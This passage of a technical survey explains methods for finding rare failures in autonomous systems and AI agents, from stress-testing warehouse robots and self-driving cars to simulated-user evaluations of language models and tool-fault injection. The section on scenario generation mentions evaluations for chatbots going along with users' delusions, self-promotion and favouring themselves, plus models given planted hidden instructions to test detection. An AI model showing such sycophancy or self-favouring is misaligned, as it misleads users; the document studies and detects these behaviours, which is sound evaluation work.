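A program runs the simulator, calculates the robustness and uses the result to choose the next conditions. For example, it might start with an ordinary stop, which has a robustness of 2.18, then try a wet floor, which lowers it to 0.81. In the third run, it keeps the wet floor, adds late braking and gets −0.19, a violation. A pass/fail score would not have shown that the wet floor brought the system closer to failure, because the first two runs both pass.

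Requirements often involve time. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America give the example of a requirement that a signal reach 10 or above within two time units whenever it falls to −10 or below. One signal has a robustness of 5 and another has a robustness of 0.5. Both meet the requirement, but a much smaller disturbance could make the second violate it.

Writing the requirement can be harder than running the search. According to the Toyota slides, "never crash" is not enough for a car, because another driver can always cause a crash. Engineers have to specify the exceptions, or the search will return many crashes that no driver could have prevented.

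Falsification also does not account for how likely a failure is. A program that only minimises robustness would return the oil spill rather than the wet floor with late brakes, although the spill is a thousand times rarer. If the program finds no violation, one may still exist in conditions it never tried.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that searches for likely failures. In the loop that *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes, the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's next step or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator applies it, and the system under test responds. The simulator then returns the disturbance's probability and whether a failure has occurred, and the adversary learns from a reward based on both.

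For a run with disturbances x₁ to x_N, the total reward is

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_N) + R.

In the version described in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), R is a constant, usually zero, if the run ends in failure. Otherwise it is −d, where d is the distance by which the run missed a failure. When the disturbances are independent, the logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely gets the highest reward.

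The penalty for not failing must be large enough that a failure earns more than an ordinary run. In the warehouse, a wet floor with late brakes earns −13.8, but an ordinary dry stop, which misses the obstacle by 2.18 metres, earns about −2.2. An adversary with this reward would therefore learn to leave the robot alone. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) includes a constant penalty, α, for runs without a failure. With α at 1,000, the ordinary stop earns about −1,002, so the adversary would learn to produce the wet floor with late brakes, which also earns more than the oil spill (−20.7).

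In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn that rewarding likely disturbances can steer the adversary away from failures. Engineers usually counter this with a hint, such as the distance between the car and a pedestrian, but they have no good hint for some systems. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used go-explore, an algorithm for problems where rewards give little guidance. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, it found failures without the distance hint in cases that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

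The method was first used on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and advises them how to avoid it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that a search in an aircraft encounter simulator found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers passed on to the ACAS X team. They also used the search to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the existing system, and concluded that ACAS X would be significantly safer. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X partly on the basis of these results. Such a test can therefore support approval of a system that sometimes fails, if engineers understand the failures and the alternative is worse.

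Adaptive stress testing doesn't give a failure rate. A system whose most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion might have thousands of other failures that are almost as likely. Calculating their combined probability requires a different method.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in the original simulator and q(x) their probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

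(1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p/q is the weight.

Suppose the engineers make half the floors wet and half the brakes late, and leave out oil spills for now. A quarter of the runs have both problems and end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5), or 4 in a million. In 300 runs, they would expect 75 collisions and an estimate of 75 × 0.000004 / 300, or one in a million. Its relative standard error is √(3/300), or 10 percent. The engineers get the same precision from 300 runs as from 100 million random ones.

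This works because the engineers knew which conditions were dangerous. If oil spills happened once in a million stops, instead of once in a billion, and the engineers didn't make them more frequent in the test, the true failure rate would be two in a million. But 300 runs would have only a 0.03 percent chance of including a spill, so the engineers would almost certainly report one in a million, with a standard error of 10 percent. If a spill did occur on an otherwise ordinary run, that run would have a weight of about 4, and the estimate would jump to about 1.3 percent, more than 6,000 times too high. In a tutorial, Sandia National Laboratories calls the underlying problem weight degeneracy, in which a few runs carry nearly all the weight.

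In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino warn that common ways of speeding up tests introduce "expert" bias and threaten the independence of the testing. If the people who designed a braking system also decide which conditions to sample more often, they may overlook the same danger in both the design and the tests. Lipkis and Agogino train an adversary to find failures, then sample from a test environment based on what it learned. This removes some of the experts' influence on the search, though someone still has to supply the simulator and the probabilities in it.

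Long runs cause another problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. A ratio of just 1.2 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of more than 80 million. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) says that existing methods do not scale to systems with long runs. It proposes adapting the probabilities to the system's current state, so that the method can change them only when that makes a failure more likely.

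### Dense reinforcement learning for driving tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), applied importance sampling to simulated traffic. They give the average US driver's crash rate as about 1.9 per million miles, and cite estimates that an automated car would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary conditions, or sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that it is as safe.

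The researchers began with a traffic simulator based on recordings of real drivers. In the test version, the other cars usually drive as they do in the recordings, but occasionally one makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the car under test. A formula that estimates crash risk picks the car and the manoeuvre, and a neural network sets the probability that the car carries it out. Because the program records this probability, it can weight each crash correctly.

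Training such a network is difficult because dangerous events are very rare in traffic. In a preliminary experiment, a network controlled the eight nearest cars, each with 33 possible actions, which gave about 1.4 trillion combinations every tenth of a second. Feng and colleagues deleted the 99.3 percent of time steps in which a crash was not possible in the near term and joined the rest together. They call this method dense learning. The network then learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

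For the main experiments, the researchers rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the crash-rate estimate and kept the rule for collecting training data fixed. When they let the network collect its own data, crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. A search can therefore find more failures without getting better at estimating their probability.

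The table compares the number of tests needed for a 90 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 30 percent.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
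| Real car on urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The researchers checked the first result by running about 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. The car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million drives. In the adversarial traffic it crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000, but after weighting, the rates for each type of crash matched those in ordinary traffic within the precision of the test. The same adversarial traffic also produced an accurate estimate for a second driving program, about 1,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic would have.

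On the two tracks, a real Lincoln car drove among virtual vehicles that its software treated as real. The track results have the highest ratios but weaker support, because their numbers for ordinary traffic are calculations that nobody could drive 25 million laps to check. All the ratios compare numbers of tests and leave out the computation used to train the network.

Later research has extended the approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense learning to test environments that adapt to the vehicle. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense learning as evidence that learning programs can actively expose failures, and proposes a "risk field" to give them frequent, interpretable signals about danger. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance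 of embodied AI* describes a general method of finding the likely failure region, concentrating the tests there and then certifying a failure probability statistically.

### Scenario generation for language models

To search for failures in a language model, developers use a second model to write varied scenarios and play the user, and a third to grade the results. They do this because a conversation has no equivalent of a friction coefficient that a program can lower.

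*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that does this in four stages. The developer first describes a behaviour, such as a chatbot going along with a user's delusions, and a model expands the description into a detailed account of what to look for. Next, the model writes scenarios, each with a situation, a user and instructions for the model under test. An agent then acts out each scenario, playing both the user and any software tools, until it elicits the behaviour or reaches a turn limit. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

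Gupta and colleagues used the tool to compare 16 models on four behaviours, running three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. To check the judge, they scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their ranking with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The agreement is good, but with only 40 transcripts, the margin of error around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also corrected the judge's instructions after seeing these two models make mistakes, and they think this partly explains why the two did best.

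They also tested whether the tool could detect behaviours they had planted. They gave a model hidden instructions to behave in one of ten odd ways, then compared it with the same model without the instructions. The scores separated the two in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed the ordinary model did about as often as the instructed one. This is good evidence that the tool can detect obvious differences, though faults that arise in training may be subtler than ones developers write into the instructions.

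The results also depended on which model ran the conversations. For one instructed quirk, growing steadily more peppy, the two models differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and by about 6 when other simulators did. A developer who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was almost absent.

The scenarios are designed to bring out the behaviour, like the wet floors and late brakes, so an elicitation rate of 20 percent does not mean that the behaviour will occur in 20 percent of real conversations. The weight p/q can't be calculated, because nobody knows how often a given scenario occurs in real use. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they generally don't know how common a behaviour really is. The rate is more useful for comparing models under the same settings. For one behaviour, models' tendency to favour themselves, the tool ranked four Claude models in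 the same order as an earlier Anthropic test, although the rates differed.

More recent projects use a similar design. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) simulated conversations with ten models and used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge whether each showed a given behaviour. It also repeated some judgements on identical transcripts, which tests the judge's consistency but would not reveal a mistake the judge makes every time.

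*CuBEs* (2026) compared seven models as simulated users and chose Gemini 3 Flash Preview because it was the cheapest and brought out the target behaviours almost as strongly as the best. That makes sense for finding failures, but a simulated user that provokes failures well is not necessarily realistic. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge in this comparison, so the scores could reflect a preference for conversations like those it would write. The researchers used human ratings to choose the model that writes the scenarios. People preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's scenarios in 32 of 40 comparisons and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's in 29 of 40, a difference too small to establish which model was better.

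### Precise estimates of the wrong rate

A search can examine only what the simulator can represent. Suppose the real warehouse has wet floors in 5 percent of stops, instead of the simulator's one in 1,000. If the brakes are still late in one stop in 1,000, the real collision rate is 50 in a million. The 300 runs would still give an estimate of one in a million, with a standard error of 10 percent. More runs would not correct this error, just as they would not with the dry simulated floor.

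Importance sampling lets the engineers vary this assumption without running more simulations. They can keep the 300 recorded runs and change the weight of each collision to (0.05/0.5) × (0.001/0.5), or 200 in a million, which gives the new rate of 50 in a million. They can do the same for any other probability they are unsure of, but they can't reweight a condition that the simulator leaves out, such as a person walking towards the robot.

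Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the adversarial traffic gives the same crash rate on average as the ordinary simulated traffic. They did not compare the estimates with crashes on public roads. They argue that the ordinary traffic represents the real world because it comes from recorded driving. This is reasonable for common behaviour, but the recordings probably contain few examples of the rare manoeuvres that matter most. The simulated cars also complete every lane change in one second. The researchers varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, and suggest adding conditions such as weather later. The test could therefore give a low and very precise crash rate for a car whose cameras fail in heavy rain.

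### False alarms

Searches also find failures that exist only in simulation, because an adversary can make the system fail by exploiting errors in the simulator as well as faults in the system. This is simulator exploitation again, except that the error now lowers the system's score. Suppose a programming error removes all friction for an instant whenever the robot crosses the line between two floor tiles. An adversary would soon learn to place obstacles just beyond those lines, where the robot would slide into them. The attackers that beat KataGo could not produce a false alarm of this kind, because the simulated game has the same rules as the real one.

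A second cause is a disturbance that is possible in the simulator but not in the world, such as a pedestrian who changes direction instantly at full speed. A third is a definition of failure that is too broad. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) notes that near misses, as well as collisions, may count as failures. A pedestrian who walks into the side of a stationary car might also count, although the car did nothing wrong. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) lists two improvements as further work, which are more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians and a stricter definition of the events of interest.

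Engineers can screen out many false alarms without real-world tests. They can repeat the run with a shorter time step, since a failure that disappears was probably a numerical error. They can try to reproduce the failure in a simulator that other people wrote, which would expose the fault at the tile lines. They can also compare the disturbance with recorded data, and ask whether a competent human in the same position would have avoided the crash. For language models, people can read a sample of high-scoring transcripts to check that the scenario makes sense and that the judge applied the definition correctly.

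The strongest check is to reproduce the failure with real equipment. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues note that engineers can run falsification on the actual hardware as well as on a simulation of it. Feng and colleagues' track tests are a compromise, with a real car driving among virtual traffic. A crash there can't result from an error in a model of the car, but it can still result from unrealistic behaviour by the traffic.

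False alarms take time to investigate, and acting on them can make the robot worse. If the engineers believed the collisions at the tile lines were real, they might make the robot brake even earlier, which would slow it down without preventing any real accidents. But they can also be too quick to dismiss a failure as unrealistic. Suppose they doubt that the brakes ever respond 0.2 seconds late, and find no such delay in the logs of 20,000 real stops. By the rule of three, the delay then occurs in less than about 1.5 of every 10,000 stops, and the estimated collision rate falls from one in a million to less than 0.15 in a million. This estimate assumes that the brakes respond as quickly on wet floors as on dry ones, which the logs can't show if they all come from dry days.

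## Test cases that mix operating conditions

Suppose the warehouse engineers accept that some floors are wet and let the robot adapt to them. At each stop, it estimates the floor's friction from how quickly it slows down. At the next obstacle, it starts braking half a metre earlier than that friction requires. On dry floors it starts braking 2.32 metres away and needs 1.82 metres to stop, and on wet floors it starts 3.69 metres away and needs 3.19. After one practice stop to get its first estimate, it passes 1,000 simulated stops on dry floors and another 1,000 on wet ones.

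When a wet floor follows a dry one, the robot still starts braking at 2.32 metres and hits the obstacle at 2.6 metres per second, just as the original robot did. If 2 percent of stops come right after a switch from dry to wet, the average success rate is 98 percent, but the success rate on those stops is zero. Neither set of tests could reveal this failure, because the previous floor always matched the current one in both.

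The failure rate depends on the order of the floors as well as on how many are wet. Suppose 5 percent of stops happen on wet floors. If wet stops come in stretches of 2.5 on average, 2 percent of all stops come right after a switch from dry to wet. If they come in stretches of 50, only 0.1 percent do. A simulator that drew each floor independently would put such a switch before 4.75 percent of stops (0.95 × 0.05). It would reveal the fault but could greatly overstate how often the fault causes a failure.

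A mixed-regime test combines several operating conditions or switches between them during the run. Developers can skip such tests only if the system's response to each condition doesn't depend on the other conditions or on what came before. The original robot always braked at the same distance, so switching conditions didn't change its response. A language-model agent bases each reply on the conversation so far, so earlier conditions can affect any later reply.

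### Conditions present together

To test whether two conditions interact, testers need four sets of runs: one with neither condition, one with each condition alone, and one with both. The robot in the previous section that started braking at 4 metres could stop in time with a wet floor or slow brakes but not both, because each used up part of the same margin.

For a customer-service agent, testers could combine a frustrated customer with a lookup tool that sometimes returns an error, since each condition may make the other worse. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built simulated customers who become more likely to get angry each time the agent reports a failure or takes too long. The agents apologised far more to these customers, which used up some of the 30 steps they had for each task. A failing tool would give the customer more reasons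 to get angry, and the agent would also spend steps on retries. The researchers varied only the customer, so this is a prediction.

One experiment tested pairs of customer behaviours. GPT-4.1-mini attempted 157 τ-bench tasks four times each and succeeded in 45.5 percent of conversations with cooperative customers. The table gives its success rates with customers who were impatient, sent incomplete messages, digressed into unrelated topics or asked for services the agent could not provide. The third column starts from 45.5 and subtracts the loss that each behaviour in the pair caused on its own.

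| Pair of behaviours | Each alone | Expected if losses add up | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient, incomplete messages | 45.1%, 45.4% | 45.0% | 38.1% |
| Impatient, digressing | 45.1%, 39.5% | 39.1% | 33.8% |
| Digressing, incomplete messages | 39.5%, 45.4% | 39.4% | 34.6% |
| Incomplete messages, unavailable services | 45.4%, 41.7% | 41.6% | 40.0% |
| Impatient, unavailable services | 45.1%, 41.7% | 41.3% | 40.9% |
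| Digressing, unavailable services | 39.5%, 41.7% | 35.7% | 36.8% |

Impatience and incomplete messages were almost harmless separately, but together they caused a 7.4-point drop. Chance could explain the smaller discrepancies in the table, since each rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

The results also depend on how testers produce the behaviour. On MultiWOZ, a set of booking tasks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 80.1 percent of the time when a more elaborate simulator played impatient customers who sent incomplete messages, and 92.4 percent when the simulated customer's instructions merely described these behaviours. Human judges preferred the more elaborate simulator in about 70 percent of comparisons. Their preference is weaker evidence of realism than giving people the same tasks, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* did.

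Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, measure the effect of a mixture as

Δ = M − W,

where M is the success rate with both conditions and W is the lower of the two rates with one condition. For impatience and incomplete messages, Δ is 38.1 − 45.1, or −7.0 points. A positive Δ does not necessarily mean that the agent copes better with the mixture. If W is already close to zero, for example, M can hardly be lower. An explicit error message may also alert the agent to a second problem that it would otherwise have missed. In their own tests of tool-calling agents, Zheng and colleagues found that results for single conditions did not explain the results for mixtures.

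### Covering many combinations with few tests

Ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Six tests are enough if the goal is only to cover every combination of values for each pair of conditions. All ten conditions are absent in the first test. Each condition is present in a different set of three tests from the other five, and there are exactly ten such sets.

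| Condition | Tests in which it is present |
|---|---|
| Impatient customer | 2, 3, 4 |
| Incomplete messages | 2, 3, 5 |
| Request for an unavailable service | 2, 3, 6 |
| Digressions | 2, 4, 5 |
| Failing lookup tool | 2, 4, 6 |
| Slow tools | 2, 5, 6 |
| Missing order details | 3, 4, 5 |
| Item out of stock | 3, 4, 6 |
| Declined payment | 3, 5, 6 |
| Customer writing in a second language | 4, 5, 6 |

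Test 1 has none of the conditions. Each condition appears in three of the other five tests, so any two conditions appear together at least once. No two conditions appear in the same three tests, so each also appears at least once without the other. For example, test 2 has an impatient customer and a failing lookup tool, test 3 has the impatient customer without the failing tool, and test 6 has the failing tool without the impatient customer.

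Such a set of tests is called a covering array. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid value combinations of a given size that appear in a test set. The six tests cover all 180 pairs of values but only 660 of the 960 triples, or 69 percent. No test combines an impatient customer, slow tools and missing order details, so an agent that fails only when all three occur will pass every test. Thirteen tests can cover all the triples, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*.

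Testers often stop at small combinations because one or two conditions trigger most software failures, according to NIST, the U.S. standards institute, which says it has never seen a failure that needed more than six. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of conditions, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the size of the combinations. With two values per condition, raising t by one about doubles the number of tests.

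This evidence comes from conventional software and may not hold for language-model agents. An agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so testers have to repeat each combination. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that a fault may appear only when more conditions combine than the tests cover, which is why engineers usually add other methods such as random testing. The paper uses covering arrays for conditions with a few values and falsification for continuous ones such as speed.

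Packing many conditions into each test also makes failures harder to explain. Tests 2 to 6 each contain six of the ten conditions, so any of the six, or some combination of them, may have caused a failure. Testers can remove conditions one at a time and rerun the test until the agent passes. They can also sometimes add to existing tests instead of starting with a new array. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the coverage of any existing set of tests and so find the missing combinations.

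### Conditions that change during a run

Pairwise tests usually fix each condition for a whole run, so they don't include switches between regimes. There are six possible ordered switches among three regimes, and n(n − 1) among n regimes. In its simplest form, sequence coverage is the share of these switches that occur in a test set.

The table shows how far from the obstacle the adaptive robot stops. It includes a third regime for oily floors, where the friction coefficient is 0.3. A negative number means the robot would have needed that much more distance to stop.

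| Previous floor | Now dry | Now wet | Now oily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.50 m | −0.87 m | −1.93 m |
| Wet | 1.87 m | 0.50 m | −0.56 m |
| Oily | 2.93 m | 1.56 m | 0.50 m |

The robot passes on dry, wet and oily floors but fails on three of the six switches between them. A single run over floors that are dry, wet, dry, oily, wet, oily and dry would include all six switches. But if a collision ends the run, the engineers won't get past the first switch, so six short runs are safer. The short runs would also expose the mistake of always testing from the worst floor to the best, which would produce no collisions.

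Covering every switch once may not be enough for a system with a longer memory. Suppose the robot averages the friction of its last ten stops. After a long dry stretch, it collides on each of its first eight wet stops, so a test with only one wet stop would record only one of those eight collisions. Engineers who know how far back the system's memory goes can choose the length of each stretch accordingly.

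Testers can build a test of this kind for a language-model agent by starting with a successful run, finding an assumption the agent relied on, and changing the environment so that the assumption no longer holds. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) does this for agents that work through a computer's command line. The goal stays the same, but the agent has to discover that something has changed. The agents recovered much of the lost performance when the researchers told them about the change, so many of the failures seem to come from not noticing or understanding it rather than from being unable to do the task another way. *StressWeb* (2026) similarly found that agents that use websites did worse when the rules of interaction changed without explanation than when the change was explicit.

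*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes a hidden rule in the middle of a run. The agent sees a series of cases, in settings such as healthcare or finance, and chooses one of four actions for each. It can test made-up cases to learn which facts matter. When the rule changes, without warning, one relevant fact stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third begins to count in the opposite direction. The score is 0 for random choices and 100 for the best possible ones.

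Eight models scored an average of 6.2 points higher when the rule stayed the same than when it changed partway through. The difference was 14.7 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and about zero for GPT-6 Sol, which scored 61.9 with the change. These scores average over the whole run, including cases before the change, so the loss after the change must be larger. The weakest models gained less than 1 point when the rule stayed the same because they hadn't learned it, so a small difference doesn't always mean that a model adapts well.

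The timing of a disturbance also matters. In *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), most models' performance fell more when misleading or faulty information arrived in the middle of a task than near the beginning or end. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) inserts its temporary tool errors at the first tool call, so every model meets them at the same step. This makes it easier to compare types of error, but an agent that handles an early error well might still fail if one arrives after it has changed half of a set of records.

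### Populations of unlike users and agents

A real shop has many types of customers. If the agent serves each customer separately and keeps nothing from earlier conversations, testers can measure its success rate with each type and average the rates, weighted by each type's share of the population. They do not need a new test for each mix of customers.

Shim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3b, only on conversations with cooperative customers. It succeeded with 91.6 percent of cooperative customers, 85.1 percent of impatient ones, 83.1 percent of those who digressed, 73.0 percent of those who sent incomplete messages and 61.2 percent of those who asked for unavailable services. If the five types are equally common, the average success rate is 78.8 percent. If 90 percent of customers are cooperative and the rest are evenly divided among the other types, the average is 90.0 percent,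 although the model still fails almost four in ten customers who ask for unavailable services. Training on all five types raised success with that group to 85.7 percent.

Testers need mixed populations when users or agents can affect one another. Two customers might want the last office chair, one deciding slowly and the other repeatedly demanding an answer. Or the agent might keep notes between conversations and distrust an honest customer after meeting one who tried to cheat the shop. To build such tests, developers can list the participant types, draw each participant from the list in stated proportions, and make sure every pair of types meets, in both orders if order could matter. The Hanabi teams that combined Grok 3 Mini with o4-mini are an example with agents as participants.

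### How much agents lose when tools fail

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors in part of a system to see how the rest responds. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and the tools they call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. The program can return an error, delay a response, never reply or alter the result. A permanent fault affects every later call it applies to, a transient fault affects one call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes.

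To choose a realistic mixture, the researchers used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in 1,774 public software projects. Of the faults they took from these discussions, 91.3 percent were permanent. They then did 1,350 runs, combining 25 tasks, two models, three kinds of agent software and three random seeds under each of three conditions: with no program in between, with the program passing everything through unchanged, and with faults. The pass-through runs showed no significant effect of the program itself, so the faults were the likely cause of any further drop.

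Fault injection lowered the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished more than 90 percent of the tasks, so a test that only checked whether they produced an answer would have missed most of the drop. The model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its score as the one with 20 billion. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection switched on, and leaving these out increases the average loss from 60 to 67 percent.

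The mixture reflects how often people report each fault, not how often it happens. People are more likely to report a problem that persists, so Iannillo and colleagues call their mixture a stress test. A permanent fault may also make a task impossible, in which case a low score doesn't show that the agent responded badly.

*AgentNoiseBench* requires that every disturbance leave the task solvable. It bases the types of disturbance on real interactions, but tunes the disturbances to reduce a strong reference model's performance as much as possible. Across 24 models, scores fell by an average of 20.8 percent. GPT-5.2's success rate on τ²-bench fell from 81 to 61 percent with faulty tools and to 72 percent with difficult users. Because of the tuning, these figures are better suited to comparing models than to predicting how much their performance will drop after release.

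In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and injected tool faults with a probability of 20 percent. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy, and the models varied more in how well they handled rephrased instructions than in how well they handled these faults. This may be because retrying often works. If each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of failing, three attempts in a row all fail only 0.8 percent of the time, whereas retrying can't fix a permanent fault. The two studies also used different models, tasks and scoring, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of retrying.

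Even "tool faults" may be too broad a category. In *AgentCheck* (2026), average scores were 8.6 to 10 out of 10 for four faults in running a tool, but 4.2 to 5.2 for four kinds of bad data. An error message is at least a sign that something is wrong. But in *AgentNoiseBench*, failures to run a tool did more damage than incorrect or incomplete results.

### Testing the training process in many simulated worlds

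The mixtures so far have varied the conditions for a finished system. In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes varying the world in which developers create the system. Developers would test a training process, the code that turns data into a trained model, by running it from the beginning in many simulated worlds. Each world would have its own synthetic training data, simulated people, and a program that checks whether the resulting AI has failed, perhaps by comparing what happens in the world with and without the AI. Kalai based the idea loosely on a 2021 paper from his time at Microsoft Research.

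Suppose the warehouse engineers write a procedure that measures a building's floors for a week and then sets the robot's braking distance. A test of the finished robot checks only the distance set for one building. To test the procedure, they could simulate 300 buildings, use it to set a distance in each, and run each robot for a simulated year. The procedure would fail in buildings whose floors are dry during the first week and wet later.

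Kalai describes a probabilistic guarantee. By the rule of three, a process that passes in 300 independently drawn worlds is unlikely to fail in more than about 1 percent of further worlds from the same distribution.

Testing 300 worlds would be expensive because each one needs its own training run, synthetic data and simulated people. Developers would presumably use much smaller models to make this affordable, but they would then have to assume that the results carry over to larger ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators examine a related problem, which is whether today's alignment techniques will still work on more capable models.

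Kalai acknowledges that the real world has to be a plausible sample from the simulated worlds. If the people who wrote the training process also design all the worlds, they may leave the same condition out of every one. He still expects a broad range of worlds to catch more problems than one carefully built simulation that turns out to be wrong. He also says the worlds may be too simple or their failure tests too strict, and people would have to agree to use the method.

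### Reporting results by regime and by switch

For the adaptive robot, a useful report would look like this:

| Previous floor and current floor | Share of stops | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, then dry | 93% | 100% |
| Wet, then wet | 3% | 100% |
| Wet, then dry | 2% | 100% |
| Dry, then wet | 2% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | 98% |

The shares are the weights, and engineers should report where they come from, such as a count of real stops. As with importance sampling, the tests don't have to be run in these proportions. Engineers can run a few hundred for each row and apply the weights afterwards. Engineers at a different warehouse can then substitute their own shares without repeating the tests. If nobody knows the shares, engineers can report how the average changes over a plausible range of shares.

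For language-model agents, the report should also include a clean baseline and name the benchmark, because the worst condition can differ between sets of tasks. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that changes to written procedures did the most damage on one benchmark, while missing information in the user's request did the most on another. Developers could not have learned which of these to fix from a single robustness score.

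Testers should report the success rate in the worst condition beside the average, along with the number of runs behind it. The lowest of many observed rates is usually too low, partly because of chance. If 20 conditions each have a true success rate of 90 percent and testers run each one 20 times, the lowest observed rate will average around 76 percent. Testers should therefore rerun the worst condition with new random seeds.

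Rare but severe failures need to be reported separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent might behave safely 99 percent of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent. In the warehouse, the engineers could report the speed of each collision as well as the success rate. The adaptive robot hits an obstacle at 2.6 metres per second when a wet floor follows a dry one, and at 3.4 metres per second when an oily floor follows a dry one.

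## Checking simulated results against deployment

The adaptive robot's 98 percent is a forecast, and the engineers can check it only by counting real stops. The comparison they should make depends on the decision they face.

### What to compare

Comparing absolute success rates is the strictest check, and developers need it if a system must reach a fixed standard. To choose among candidates, they only need the simulator to rank them correctly. A company replacing an older model may mainly want to know whether a certain failure will become more or less common. To fix faults before release, developers need the simulator to produce the same kinds of failure as real use, but the simulated customers in τ-bench often did not do this.

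Three measures are enough for most of these comparisons. Correlation, used earlier for Habitat, measures how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line, and rank correlation applies the same measure to the systems' ranks. A rank violation is a pair of systems that the simulator puts in the wrong order, and its severity is the difference between their real scores. Calibration error is the average absolute difference between simulated and real scores.

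Suppose three systems go through two simulators and are then used in the world.

| | Real success rate | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| System B | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| System C | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Correlation with real rates | | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Rank violations, out of 3 pairs | | 0 | 1 |
| Calibration error | | 20 points | 5.7 points |

Simulator 1 ranks the systems correctly but overstates every score by 20 points. If the requirement is 75 percent, developers who trust its scores will approve B and C, and both will fall short in deployment. They could correct the scores by subtracting 20 from each, provided the simulator overstates the next system's score by the same amount. Simulator 2 gives more accurate scores, but developers who use it to pick the best system will choose B over C, even though B scores 10 points lower in deployment.

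Correlation also depends on which systems are in the comparison. Suppose the developers add a very poor system that succeeds 5 percent of the time in the world and 10 percent in Simulator 2. The correlation rises from 0.76 to 0.98, although the simulator still ranks B ahead of C.

### Video models that stand in for robots

Trials on real robots take a lot of people's time. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. Several research groups therefore test robots in world models that generate video.

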